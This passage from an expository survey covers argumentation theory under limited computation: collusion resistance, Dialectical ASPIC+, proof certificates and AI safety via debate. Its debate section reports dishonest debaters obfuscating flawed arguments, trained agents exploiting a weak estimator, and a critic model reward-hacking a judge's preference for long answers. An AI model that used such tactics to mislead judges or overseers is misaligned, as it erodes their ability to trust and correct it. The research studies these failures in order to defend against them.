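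The idea that hardness might discourage such behaviour comes from voting theory. In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that people may not try to manipulate an election if it is too hard to compute which vote would change the result. Maher calls a game resistant to collusion or espionage if exploiting the corruption belongs to a higher complexity class than playing honestly. This assumes that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are distinct.

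Under grounded semantics, an honest player has to answer one NP question per turn. The whole game is therefore in Δ2p, the class of problems that a program can solve with polynomially many NP questions, where each may depend on earlier answers. Colluders have to find a sequence of moves that leaves the loser with no legal move. It must work against every set of arguments the loser could still play, which makes the problem Σ2p-complete. Σ2p contains Δ2p and is probably larger, so the game is resistant to collusion.

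A spy has a harder problem, because it knows the other player's arguments but doesn't control how that player uses them. To be sure of winning, it needs a reply to every move the other player could make at each turn until the game ends. Finding such a strategy is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. Governatori and colleagues report the same result for stable, preferred and several other semantics, so all of these are resistant to espionage.

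Under stable semantics, resistance to collusion depends on the proponent's goal. A graph can have several stable extensions, so the proponent may want its argument accepted in at least one, in every one, or in more than half. The table shows how hard it is to collude to make the proponent win. "Honest play" refers to the player with the harder task, and the last column gives the result if each move must also be minimal, a rule discussed below.

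| Semantics and aim | Honest play | Collusion | Resistant? | Resistant with minimal moves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Δ2p | Σ2p | yes | yes |
| Stable, at least one extension | Δ3p | Σ3p | yes | yes |
| Stable, every extension | Δ3p | Σ2p | no | yes |
| Stable, more than half | requires counting extensions | one step harder | yes | yes |

If the proponent needs acceptance in every extension, choosing even a single honest move is a Σ2p problem, because the chosen arguments must work in all the extensions. Planning a whole collusive game is no harder. The overview lists two more aims for the case without resistance, which are almost the same under stable semantics. A stable extension either accepts or rejects each argument, so "never rejected" means "accepted in every extension". The other aim also requires that at least one extension exist.

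The 2016 paper also reported no resistance when the proponent needs only one extension. The later overview places that collusion problem in Σ3p, which makes the game resistant. The higher class fits the problem's structure, because the colluders need some sequence of moves such that, for every set the loser could still play, some extension contains the proponent's argument.

### Rules that make collusion harder to hide

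Colluders need to plan carefully only if someone is checking their play. Maher proposes an audit in which an outside body sets standards for honest play and tests whether the players meet them. The first standard is that players may not give up while they still have a legal move. The bribed lawyer meets this standard because he or she has no legal move left by the end.

A second standard should therefore forbid volunteering the server logs, but it must never stop an honest player from making its best move. Requiring the fewest possible arguments could stop it, because a player might have to rebut two points with a single argument and then lose to a single reply, when two separate arguments would have survived. Maher instead requires a minimal move, which would no longer change the outcome if the player dropped any of its arguments. The expiry objection alone was enough, so adding the logs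 violates this standard.

Maher proves that a minimal move is always at least as good as the same move with superfluous arguments added. If the opponent later makes a move that the extra arguments would have prevented, the player can add them then. The player loses nothing by waiting and sees more of the opponent's arguments.

But the proof assumes that one player succeeds exactly when the other fails, which is not true of symmetric games. In the symmetric dispute about the road, the opponent wins only by playing the driver's report before it is needed. If the opponent waits, the report can cancel the ploughing rule but cannot establish that the road is impassable. An auditor who applied the minimality standard to this game would forbid the opponent from playing the report early.

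In the asymmetric games that Maher analyses, the standard makes collusion computationally harder because the colluders must ensure that every move is minimal. When the proponent must succeed in every stable extension, this raises the collusion problem from Σ2p to Σ3p, while honest play stays at Δ3p. Under the standard, every aim in the table is resistant to collusion.

No list of standards can expose all collusion. Governatori and colleagues describe a game in which the opponent can choose between two objections, and the proponent can answer only one of them. An honest opponent doesn't know which one that is and may pick the answerable one by mistake, while a colluding opponent picks it on purpose. A standard that forbade this choice would have to rely on the proponent's private arguments.

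### How much protection does this give?

In the game with two objections, the colluders need almost no computation. The proponent tells the opponent which objection it can answer, and the opponent plays that one. The game still belongs to a class that is resistant to collusion, because resistance describes only the worst case. Governatori and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests of how hard the problems are in practice and research on approximate methods.

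Many real disputes may be small enough for brute force. Suppose each of two players has five private arguments and at most five turns. A player uses each argument on one of those turns or never, so there are at most 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, ways to plan the game. A computer can check them all in minutes. With 20 arguments and 20 turns each, the number is about 8 × 10⁵², which is too many for brute force, though a better search might still succeed.

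A manipulator may also benefit without a strategy that wins against every reply, which is what the PSPACE result is about. If the opponent in the road dispute learns about the ploughing contract, it can see at once that it should play the driver's report together with the snow. The overview lists espionage that reveals only some of the other side's arguments as a topic for future work.

The auditor faces hard problems too. To confirm that the loser had no legal move left, an auditor has to rule out every set of arguments the loser could still have played. This is coNP-complete under grounded semantics, and it requires access to the loser's private arguments. If the auditor has a time limit, colluders may only need to leave the loser a last move that is hard to find, which an honest player could also have missed.

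Governatori and colleagues defend resistance as a "back-stop" for cases that standards cannot catch. It is enough for resistance to make collusion harder and less reliable in large disputes, even if some colluders still succeed. They also assume that players caught colluding will be penalised, which gives a colluder a reason to plan a convincing game instead of just conceding.

Fast SAT solvers do not necessarily defeat this defence. If an agent could answer any NP question in one step, honest play under grounded semantics would become easy, but planning collusion would still be NP-hard. In practice, however, solvers also handle many problems above NP, as the 2025 argumentation competition showed, so colluders may be able to solve theirs too.

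### The planner's burden and the receiver's burden

Malicious argumentation, in which a sender adds complexity that the receiver cannot work through, distributes the computation differently. Maher analyses how hard it is to plan a corrupt game, while Denzinger is concerned with how hard it is to check an argument. The comparison that follows is an inference from their separate results.

A colluder or spy has to solve the planning problem for a particular dispute. The arguments and the conflicts between them are largely fixed before the game begins, and they may make that problem easy. Worst-case hardness therefore gives little assurance that a particular manipulator will face a hard problem.

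A sender of malicious arguments can choose the problem the receiver has to solve. It needs only one formula that is hard for the receiver, and it can write out a large pigeonhole formula almost instantly. Some hard cases are therefore enough to make this exploit possible, but not enough to prevent collusion or espionage.

The two methods can also reinforce each other. In a strategic argumentation game, a player who cannot change the outcome loses. If the game allows classical formulas and has a time limit, a dishonest player may win with a single padded argument that the other player cannot refute in time. The dishonest player does not need to plan later moves, so resistance to collusion and espionage does not prevent this.

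Agents can prevent padding from hiding a defect without making corruption any easier to plan. If they argue with listed rules that have no variables, checking is fast, but choosing which rules to play is still NP-complete. Governatori and colleagues report that games in one such logic, where inference takes linear time, are resistant to both collusion and espionage. Honest players also face the difficulty of choosing a move, and one who runs out of time loses even if a winning reply exists.

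## Can a framework stay consistent when agents cannot check everything?

Agents that restrict themselves to listed rules can check arguments quickly, but they give up much of what classical logic can express. D'Agostino and Modgil keep classical logic and drop two of the three checks. Their framework lets an agent put forward an argument without first checking that its premises are consistent or that all of them are needed. If the premises contradict one another, an opponent can show this during the exchange. D'Agostino and Modgil developed the framework for classical logic in 2018 and extended it to ASPIC+ in 2020, under the name Dialectical ASPIC+.

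People often expose contradictions by reasoning from what their opponents accept. D'Agostino and Modgil cite a dialogue by Galileo in which Simplicio holds that heavier bodies fall faster. His opponent Salviati asks what happens if someone ties a light stone to a heavy one. On Simplicio's view, the light stone should slow the heavy one, but the two together are heavier than the heavy stone alone, so they should also fall faster. The contradiction follows from what Simplicio accepts, so Salviati doesn't need a theory of his own.

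### Commitments and suppositions

D'Agostino and Modgil divide the premises of an argument into commitments, which the speaker accepts as true, and suppositions, which the speaker assumes only for the sake of argument. They write an argument as (Δ, Γ, α), with commitments Δ, suppositions Γ and claim α. Together, Δ and Γ must entail α, but they need not be consistent and may include superfluous premises.

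In the rain example, argument B derives ¬p from ¬q and p→q. Its speaker can now express it as ({¬q}, {p→q}, ¬p), meaning "the road is dry, and supposing you are right that rain makes the road wet, it did not rain." In standard classical argumentation, the speaker would also have to accept p→q, and might then have to defend it against a third agent.

Dialectical ASPIC+ applies the same labels to ordinary premises and to the conclusions of default steps. Axioms need no label, because no argument can attack them.

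An argument can attack another only on the premises the other commits to. Usually the attacker's claim contradicts one of these premises, and the attack fails if the agent strictly prefers that premise to the attacking argument. An argument whose claim is a contradiction (⊥) attacks any argument that commits to at least one of the attacker's suppositions, because that premise contributes to the contradiction.

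An argument for ⊥ that has no commitments, like Salviati's, shows that the other side's premises are inconsistent on their own. Its attacks succeed whatever the preferences, and no argument can attack it because it has no commitments.

When an agent defends a set of arguments, a challenger may suppose anything the set commits to. A reply from the set may suppose only what that challenger commits to. The agent answers each challenger separately because challengers need not agree with one another. The agent's conclusions are the claims of the accepted arguments that suppose nothing.

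### What the agent must be able to build

The framework does not assume that an agent builds every possible argument. It makes three assumptions about the arguments the agent has built:

- P1: For every argument, the agent also has the smaller arguments it contains. In classical logic, these are the individual premises, such as ({p}, ∅, p).
- P2: For every argument, the agent also has the versions that label its premises differently as commitments and suppositions.
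- P3: If the agent has arguments for two contradictory claims, and neither argument supposes anything, it also has an argument for ⊥ from their combined premises. The 2018 version also allows an argument for ⊥ from the premises of just one of them.

From these assumptions, D’Agostino and Modgil prove that the conclusions of an admissible extension never include ⊥ or two contradictory claims. Suppose an extension contained an argument for α from premises Δ and an argument for ¬α from premises Γ. By P3, the agent can derive ⊥ from Δ and Γ together, and by P2 it can treat all those premises as suppositions. The extension commits to all of them, so a challenger can use this argument for ⊥ against it. Nothing can attack this argument, so the extension cannot defend its members against it and is not admissible.

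The proof works for any preference order, whereas standard ASPIC+ needs the order to meet certain conditions. It also covers every admissible extension, while the ASPIC+ result covers only complete ones. Covering admissible extensions is useful in a dialogue, where an agent usually defends a claim with a few arguments and does not work out everything else it could accept.

However, the closure postulate becomes weaker. If an extension's premises entail a conclusion, the extension must include it only if the agent has built an argument for it from those premises. An agent that accepts a and b without working out that they entail c still satisfies the weaker postulate.

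P2 looks computationally demanding, because an argument with 40 premises has over a trillion possible labellings. D'Agostino and Modgil reply that relabelling requires no new reasoning, and they expect agents will not need to list every labelling in practice. They do not specify which labellings an agent must list to keep the guarantees.

### Fewer arguments in the timetable example

In the timetable example, the premises are that today is a public holiday (p), that the bus runs on holidays (p⊃q) and that the bus does not run on holidays (p⊃¬q). An agent can derive both that the bus runs today (q) and that it does not (¬q). A standard ASPIC+ agent may need three more arguments to avoid accepting both, but a dialectical agent needs only one.

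| Premises | Claim | Standard ASPIC+ | Dialectical ASPIC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, p⊃q | ¬(p⊃¬q) | may be needed | not needed |
| p, p⊃¬q | ¬(p⊃q) | may be needed | not needed |
| p⊃q, p⊃¬q | ¬p | may be needed | not needed |
| p, p⊃q, p⊃¬q | ⊥ | not used | needed |

Once the agent has q and ¬q, it can derive ⊥ in one more step. If it supposes all three premises, the resulting argument defeats any attempt to accept both q and ¬q.

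Relabelled versions of this argument replace the missing counterarguments. For example, a challenger can commit to the two timetables and suppose p, and so attack the premise that today is a holiday. Without preferences, each of the three premises can be attacked this way, so a cautious agent accepts none of them. A standard ASPIC+ agent reaches the same result if it builds all three counterarguments.

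The agent still has to derive both q and ¬q. If it derives q and runs out of time before deriving ¬q, P3 does not apply. The agent then concludes that the bus runs and accepts all three premises, although they contradict one another.

### Keeping out irrelevant information

In the café example, an agent uses a dispute about whether a café is open to derive that a road is not slippery. In Dialectical ASPIC+, the agent can suppose both sides of the dispute and derive ⊥. Nothing can attack this argument, so the grounded extension includes it. It defeats the inconsistent argument that the road is not slippery, so the agent again concludes that the road is slippery.

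The guarantee against contamination needs a fourth assumption, P4. If part of an argument shares no symbols with the rest of the argument or with its claim, P4 requires the agent to have built either an argument for ⊥ from that part or an argument for the same claim without it. In the café example, the agent needs the dispute to derive that the road is not slippery, so under P4 it must also have derived ⊥ from the dispute.

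An agent that builds its own arguments can meet P4 with little effort. In the proof system that D'Agostino and Modgil use, an agent must derive ⊥ before it can derive an unrelated claim from a contradiction, so an agent that has built such an argument has already found the contradiction.

Preferences can also cause contamination, as in the earlier example where adding irrelevant information to an argument let its attack succeed. To rule this out in classical logic, D'Agostino and Modgil require that irrelevant premises never make an argument stronger. If the agent also uses default rules, irrelevant premises must not make an argument weaker either.

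The common Elitist comparison ranks one argument below another if the agent prefers one of its premises less than every premise of the other. Padding cannot make an argument stronger under this comparison, because the weak premise is still there. But padding with a weak premise can lower an argument's rank, so the comparison fails the stricter condition for default rules.

This condition on preferences is unnecessary if the proof system excludes such padding. For classical logic, D'Agostino and Modgil prove that only a mild requirement then remains: the agent must not prefer every premise in a contradictory set to the argument that exposes the contradiction. In 2020 they expected a similar result for Dialectical ASPIC+ but had not yet proved it.

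### Depth-bounded logics

P1 to P4 do not limit the work needed to build an argument. D'Agostino and Modgil limit it by using depth-bounded logics, which restrict the use of reasoning by cases.

Most of the rules in these logics, such as reasoning by elimination, use only information the agent already has. One other rule lets the agent reason by cases. If a claim follows both when some formula is true and when it is false, the agent can conclude the claim without knowing whether the formula is true.

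An agent may need to distinguish further cases within a case. The depth of a proof is the largest number of case assumptions in force at once, and a claim follows at depth k if it has a proof of depth at most k. At depth 0, as *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) explains, the agent uses only information it actually holds. With no depth limit, the result is classical logic. The paper uses these logics to define degrees of belief that approach ordinary probabilities as the depth increases.

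Deriving ¬p from p⊃q and p⊃¬q needs depth one. At depth 0 the agent cannot apply either conditional, because it knows neither whether p is true nor whether q is. It therefore considers two cases:

1. If p is true, both q and ¬q follow. This is a contradiction, so anything follows in this case, including ¬p.
2. If p is false, ¬p holds immediately.

The agent can conclude ¬p because it holds in both cases. This is one of the counterarguments that standard ASPIC+ may need in the timetable example, and an agent limited to depth 0 cannot build it. That agent can still derive ⊥ from all three premises, because p is one of them. The dialectical version therefore detects this conflict with less reasoning.

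If the premises and claim contain n symbols in total, an agent can decide whether the claim follows at depth k in a number of steps at most proportional to nᵏ⁺². The table converts this bound into running times for 1,000 symbols at a billion steps per second, ignoring constant factors.

| Depth | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁶ | a thousandth of a second |
| 1 | 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 2 | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
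| 3 | 10¹⁵ | 12 days |
| 4 | 10¹⁸ | 32 years |

These are upper limits, so many checks will finish sooner. The limit is polynomial for each depth k, but the exponent rises with k, so no single polynomial covers every depth.

A depth limit has a clearer meaning than a time limit. Two agents that check up to depth two will agree on what follows, even if one has a faster computer or a better solver. The consistency guarantee also holds at each depth, because relabelling premises and combining two contradictory conclusions do not require deeper proofs.

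### What a dishonest agent can still do

D'Agostino and Modgil designed their framework for agents with limited resources, but their theorem does not prevent a sender from hiding a contradiction. For example, the sender can assert the clauses of a large pigeonhole formula as separate premises. If the receiver never derives ⊥ or two contradictory claims from them, the theorem still holds for its conclusions, even though its premises cannot all be true.

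A depth limit does not solve this problem, because the sender can choose a contradiction that lies deeper than the limit. Suppose the receiver splits cases on one letter at a time. In one of the two cases the letter is false, which closes one hole to one pigeon. With n holes, every pigeon still has at least two open holes after the receiver has assumed n−2 letters false, so the receiver cannot yet derive a contradiction. For 40 holes, it therefore needs a depth of at least 39.

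D'Agostino and Modgil acknowledge that an agent may unwittingly commit to inconsistent premises, and they do not claim to find such contradictions. Their theorems exclude only inconsistency that an agent has "recognised", either by deriving ⊥ or by building two arguments with contradictory claims. When they call the framework "fully rational" under resource bounds, they mean that it satisfies their versions of the postulates for the arguments agents have built.

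The framework does help if the dishonest agent uses its premises to attack something the receiver believes. In the earlier exploit, the sender uses a contradictory set H to argue that the road is dry, against a camera reading that it is wet. The receiver can now answer without finding the contradiction in H. It commits to the camera reading, supposes H and derives ⊥, because the sender's claim contradicts the reading. Without preferences, the two sides defeat each other and a cautious agent accepts neither. The sender can still stop the receiver from accepting the camera reading, but can no longer get it to accept that the road is dry.

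P4 adds little protection here. If H shares no letters with the claim, P4 assumes that the receiver has already derived ⊥ from H, which the receiver cannot do in time. If the sender has worked the claim's letter into every clause of H, as in the disguise described earlier, P4 does not apply.

The framework also gives a dishonest agent a new way to exploit the receiver, by falsely accusing an honest agent of contradicting itself. The dishonest agent presents the honest agent's premises as suppositions and claims that ⊥ follows. This argument is especially harmful if the receiver accepts arguments it has not finished checking when time runs out, because it has no commitments for anyone to attack. The honest agent can refute the accusation by giving one assignment that makes all its premises true, if it knows one. The assignment shows that the argument is invalid but does not attack it, so the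 receiver must also be willing to withdraw arguments it has admitted. D'Agostino and Modgil recommend that arguments include their proofs, which would let the receiver reject a false accusation.

A receiver can also protect itself from false charges by admitting only arguments that it can verify within its depth limit. It then rejects every argument that needs a deeper proof, including valid ones. The conference planner's argument, for example, would fail this test at any practical depth.

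### Later work

D'Agostino and Modgil's original results apply to a set of arguments the agent has already built. Van Berkel and Modgil (2024), in *A Nonmonotonic Proof Theory for Dialectical Argumentation Under Bounded Resources*, combine building arguments with evaluating them. Their system marks each argument as introduced, accepted or rejected. It accepts an argument once it has rejected all the relevant attackers, and rejects an argument once it has accepted one that defeats it. They prove that the system gives exactly the same results as the dialectical grounded semantics and works for many logics other than classical logic. But the rule for accepting an argument covers every attacker the agent can derive with its resources, so the agent must rule out attackers it has not yet built.

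Suppositions can also help a cautious agent reach a conclusion. For example, someone is considering three conferences, A, B and C. Attending both A and B would rule out C, but the budget does not cover both, so the person should be able to attend C. In the standard approach, the agent would have to commit to attending A or B to refute the argument against C. In the dialectical approach, it can suppose that the person attends A and use the budget to show that they cannot also attend B. The grounded extension then includes attending C without including attending A or attending B.

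*A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds* (Van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil, 2025) compares the framework with Gerhard Brewka's preferred subtheories, an established way to reason from ranked beliefs. A preferred subtheory contains as many of the highest-ranked beliefs as are jointly consistent, then as many as can be consistently added from each lower rank. Different choices can produce different subtheories. The paper proves that a claim follows from at least one preferred subtheory exactly when it belongs to at least one preferred extension of the dialectical framework. Under grounded semantics, every conclusion of the framework follows from all the preferred subtheories, but the framework misses some claims that follow from all of them. It still gives more of these claims than the standard approach does.

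If the agent's logic is bounded, "consistent" in this comparison means that the agent cannot derive ⊥ within its limit. A preferred subtheory can therefore contain a large pigeonhole formula, even though that formula is contradictory, and still match the argumentation framework exactly.

In 2018, D'Agostino and Modgil planned to extend their framework to persuasion dialogues, in which agents add premises to a public commitment store. Van Berkel and colleagues describe their 2025 result as a step toward such dialogues.

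## Can the speaker be made to carry the cost of checking?

D'Agostino and Modgil recommend that arguments include their proofs. Speakers could go further and attach a certificate for each condition that the receiver has to check. The speaker would then have to find the certificates, and the receiver would only have to verify them.

### Certificates for one argument

Suppose a warden argues that both gates of a park are open. Let x mean that the north gate is open and y that the south gate is open. The warden has three premises:

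1. x∨y: at least one gate is open.
2. x∨¬y: if the south gate is open, so is the north gate.
3. ¬x∨y: if the north gate is open, so is the south gate.

To show that the premises are consistent, the warden sends the assignment that makes x and y both true. The receiver checks each premise once under this assignment and finds that it is true.

To show that the premises entail x∧y, the warden adds the negated claim, ¬x∨¬y, as clause 4 and derives a contradiction. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives a two-step proof for these four clauses:

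| Step | New clause | Hint | What the receiver checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | If x is false, clause 1 makes y true, and clause 2 is then false. |
| 6 | contradiction | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 is then false. |

The hints list the clauses to use, in order, so the receiver doesn't have to search for them. The receiver's work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof. To show minimality as well, the warden sends an additional assignment for each premise. For example, if both gates are closed, premise 1 is false but the other two premises and the negated claim are true.

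### The proofs that solvers write

Speakers don't have to write these proofs by hand. According to *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026), solvers in the main track of the annual SAT competition have had to produce them since 2016. The most common formats differ in how much work they leave to the checker:

- DRAT lists the clauses that the solver deduced, in order, and notes which ones it later deleted. The checker has to find the earlier clauses that justify each step.
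- LRAT adds hints like those in the table. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking an LRAT proof now takes less time than finding one with the solver CaDiCaL.
- VeriPB, which *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes, treats clauses as inequalities. With 1 for true and 0 for false, x∨y becomes x + y ≥ 1, and a proof can add and scale such inequalities.

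The receiver needs to trust only its own checker, and researchers have formally verified several such checkers. Proofs can still be so large that they are hard to store and check. *Apply All, Prove Once* addresses this by letting a proof establish a general lemma once and reuse it.

VeriPB would help the conference planner, who argues that 41 sessions cannot fit in 40 rooms at the same hour. For each room, the planner combines the clauses about pairs of sessions into one inequality limiting the room to one session. Adding the 40 inequalities shows that the rooms hold at most 40 sessions, one fewer than needed. This takes about 36,000 arithmetic steps, whereas the resolution proof described earlier needs about 1.1 trillion clauses, so a receiver that would have timed out on the resolution proof can now accept the argument.

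### Valid arguments without short proofs

No proof format can make every valid argument quick to check. In *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, Cook and Reckhow (1979) define a proof system broadly, as any method of writing proofs that a program can check in polynomial time and that covers every tautology (a formula true under all assignments). An entailment is valid exactly when "if the premises, then the claim" is a tautology.

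Unless NP equals coNP, every proof system leaves some tautologies without short proofs, meaning proofs no longer than a fixed polynomial in the formula's length. If a system gave every tautology a short proof, that proof would be a witness that the formula is a tautology, so recognising tautologies would be an NP problem. Every coNP problem translates into recognising tautologies, so NP would equal coNP.

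Which tautologies are hard depends on the proof system, since a system could adopt any one of them as an axiom. Krajíček's *The Cook-Reckhow definition* calls the pigeonhole formula the prime example of a tautology that is hard for weaker systems, but it has short proofs in stronger ones. Agents should therefore agree on a strong proof format, which lets more honest speakers prove their arguments and admits no invalid ones if the checker is correct.

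### Certificates compared with a timeout

A contradictory support has no satisfying assignment, and a claim that does not follow from its support has no proof. If receivers require these certificates, a dishonest agent can't get either kind of argument accepted, however complicated it makes the formulas.

Rejecting every argument whose check times out also keeps these arguments out, but it rejects more valid ones than a certificate requirement does. If the receiver's solver can finish a check within the time limit, the speaker could have run the same solver and sent its proof. A certificate requirement therefore excludes no valid argument that the timeout rule would admit, provided that the speaker has as much computing power as the receiver and the certificate format covers the solver's methods. It also admits arguments like the planner's, which the timeout rule would reject. In the earlier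 invented example, the receiver rejected 45 of 900 valid arguments. If the senders of 40 of these had short proofs, a receiver that required certificates would reject only the other five.

Certificates reduce the risk of isolation that Denzinger warns about, but do not remove it. A speaker may have a valid argument but no proof of it. A weather sensor, for example, may have too little computing power to run a solver. It could ask another agent for the certificate, and the receiver would not have to trust that agent.

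Certificates for single arguments still leave some defects undetected. A dishonest agent can assert the clauses of a pigeonhole formula one at a time, each with a trivial certificate. The receiver could instead demand an assignment that satisfies everything in the speaker's commitment store. That would expose a single speaker, but two accomplices could evade it by each asserting half the clauses, because either half is consistent by itself. The requirement would also stop an honest agent from arguing from conflicting premises, which standard dialogue systems allow.

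A speaker also cannot certify that the receiver's private beliefs contain no attacker. Even when the knowledge base is public, there is not always a short certificate that it contains no attacker, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

In first-order logic, a speaker can prove any valid entailment, but no certificate format covers every consistent set of premises. If one did, an agent could search for a certificate and for a contradiction at the same time, and one search would always succeed. Consistency would then be decidable, which it is not.

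### Letting an opponent look for the flaw

The receiver can also rely on an opponent who wants to expose a defect. Suppose a speaker claims that a public knowledge base contains no attacker of its premise p. The opponent names a set of formulas and gives an assignment that makes them all true. If the set does not entail ¬p, the speaker can reply with an assignment that makes both the set and p true. The receiver only has to check the two assignments. An opponent who finds a real attacker wins, and if none exists, the speaker can answer every challenge.

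Longer exchanges can settle harder questions. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* that a polynomial-time judge can in principle settle any PSPACE problem this way. With a quantified Boolean formula, for instance, one debater chooses values for the ∃ letters and the other for the ∀ letters, and the judge then evaluates the formula. But the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. An opponent with limited time may miss a flaw.

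Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can exploit this. In their experiments with human debaters, the dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was flawed, although neither could locate the flaw. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, so the opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false. But the opponent would have to find a factor to say which, and no known method does that quickly.

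Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, but they could not distinguish flawed arguments about physics questions from honest ones. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. A program can check every step of a formal proof, so the problem is worse for arguments that a person has to assess.

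Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which a prover divides its claim into subclaims and its opponent, the estimator, gives each a probability without having to find the flaw. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this for the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error it correctly identifies. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, in which case the estimate is off by only 0.1 and the prover earns little.

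In a debate between a prover and an estimator, an honest prover who can answer all its subclaims provably earns a positive expected reward against any estimator if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of probability at most ε in each subclaim change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of studies support a drug and the conclusion depends on the majority, ρ is 4. Against any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power can provably limit the prover's average reward, whether or not the argument is stable.

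If a conclusion needs all of its q subclaims, however, ρ equals q. For a proof of 1,000 steps, this method is therefore no better than checking every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims, which means relying on certificates again. Their bound on the estimator's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), so ten subclaims multiply the bound by about a billion. In July 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem that came from their original definition of stability.

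Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obtain a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. It holds for every question, not only on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The opponent can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim to examine. Suppose the prover claims that two-thirds of papers support its view when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers it counts as supportive are then misdescribed, so checking one of them at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing the false claim. If the prover instead claims that 50 out of 99 papers support its view, it loses because a single error could reverse the majority.

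These guarantees do not show that trained agents will learn to play honestly. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator from a one-billion-parameter language model on questions about long texts. The agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play instead of learning to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the training method, and say that scale alone does not explain it, though an experiment with one small model is weak evidence for the claim about scale.

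### Limits on length and checking time

A restricted language, such as Horn clauses, makes every argument quick to check, but agents can no longer express many ordinary alternatives. Limiting the number of letters keeps the full language. With at most 30 letters, a computer that tests a billion assignments per second can finish any test in about a second. The planner's argument has 1,641 letters, so this limit would exclude it even though it has a manageable proof. Agents that use certificates should limit the certificate's length instead, because that determines how much work the receiver has to do.

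Length can also influence judges who are not running a formal check. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic, and the judge remained reliable for longer. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped the critic from explaining some points clearly.

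People may have the same weakness. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the evidence to sway the judge. Together, these techniques moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No technique had a statistically significant effect by itself, so the study does not establish that length alone sways people. It also tested only techniques that had already swayed at least one language model.

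Agents could also limit the time others spend checking each speaker's arguments. In the earlier Exhaust and Protract example, a dishonest agent used up an hour with twelve arguments that took five minutes each to check. If each of six speakers had ten minutes of checking time, the dishonest agent would use up its share after two arguments, leaving 50 minutes for the others. But it could join under several names to get more time. It could also make a simple false claim, such as that all 41 sessions fit, and leave the planner to do the lengthy work of refuting it.

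Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which subclaim to examine next. This stopped dishonest debaters from returning to the same question indefinitely, but it did not solve the obfuscated arguments problem.

### Can a speaker's behaviour reveal dishonesty?

A reputation system would let receivers give less time to speakers with a bad record. For this to work, the record has to distinguish dishonest speakers from honest ones. Kontarinis and Toni tested whether behaviour in a debate predicts lying or hiding information. They used three measures:

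- Activity is the share of a user's turns in which the user contributes something instead of passing.
- Opinionatedness measures how consistently the user's contributions push the evaluation of the main issue in one direction.
- Classifiability measures how closely the user's contributions match one of several known viewpoints.

They predicted that users who lie more than average would be unusually active and opinionated but hard to classify, and that users who hide information more than average would be opinionated but inactive. To test this, they simulated 100,000 debates with 12 users each. Each debate had three viewpoints, and each viewpoint had one honest user, one who could lie, one who could hide information and one who could do both.

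| Prediction | Users flagged | Flagged correctly | Share of actual cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| lies more than average | 237,237 | 69% | 41% |
| hides more than average | 404,892 | 52% | 54% |

Both predictions are better than flagging users at random, since about a third of users lied more than average and about a third hid more than average. But a system that punished everyone it flagged would often punish the wrong person. The hiding prediction was right for about 69% of users, while flagging nobody would have been right for about 67%.

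The simulated users also followed fixed strategies, whereas real liars could change their behaviour to avoid detection. Kontarinis and Toni call their results preliminary and suggest testing on real debates and comparing users' behaviour across debates. A reputation system would need that comparison.

The experiment cannot show whether these measures detect needless complexity. Its arguments are points in a graph, without premises or formulas, so none is harder to check than another. A sender of malicious arguments could have any level of activity or opinionatedness. A measure of complexity would have to examine the contents of the arguments, and it might still flag the honest planner.

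Certificates would give a reputation system better evidence than timeouts do, because anyone can confirm that a certificate is wrong, while a checker that times out can't tell whether the argument was defective. A bad certificate could still result from a software error, and a speaker with a ruined reputation could return under a new name.

The table compares what each measure can do by itself.

| Measure | What it stops | Cost to honest speakers | What it leaves open |
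|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for each argument | contradictory supports and claims that do not follow | finding certificates; losing valid arguments without a manageable proof | false premises; contradictions spread across arguments; attackers that nobody has found |
| A satisfying assignment for the whole commitment store | contradictions among one speaker's assertions | finding new assignments as the store grows; not arguing from conflicting premises | contradictions split between accomplices |
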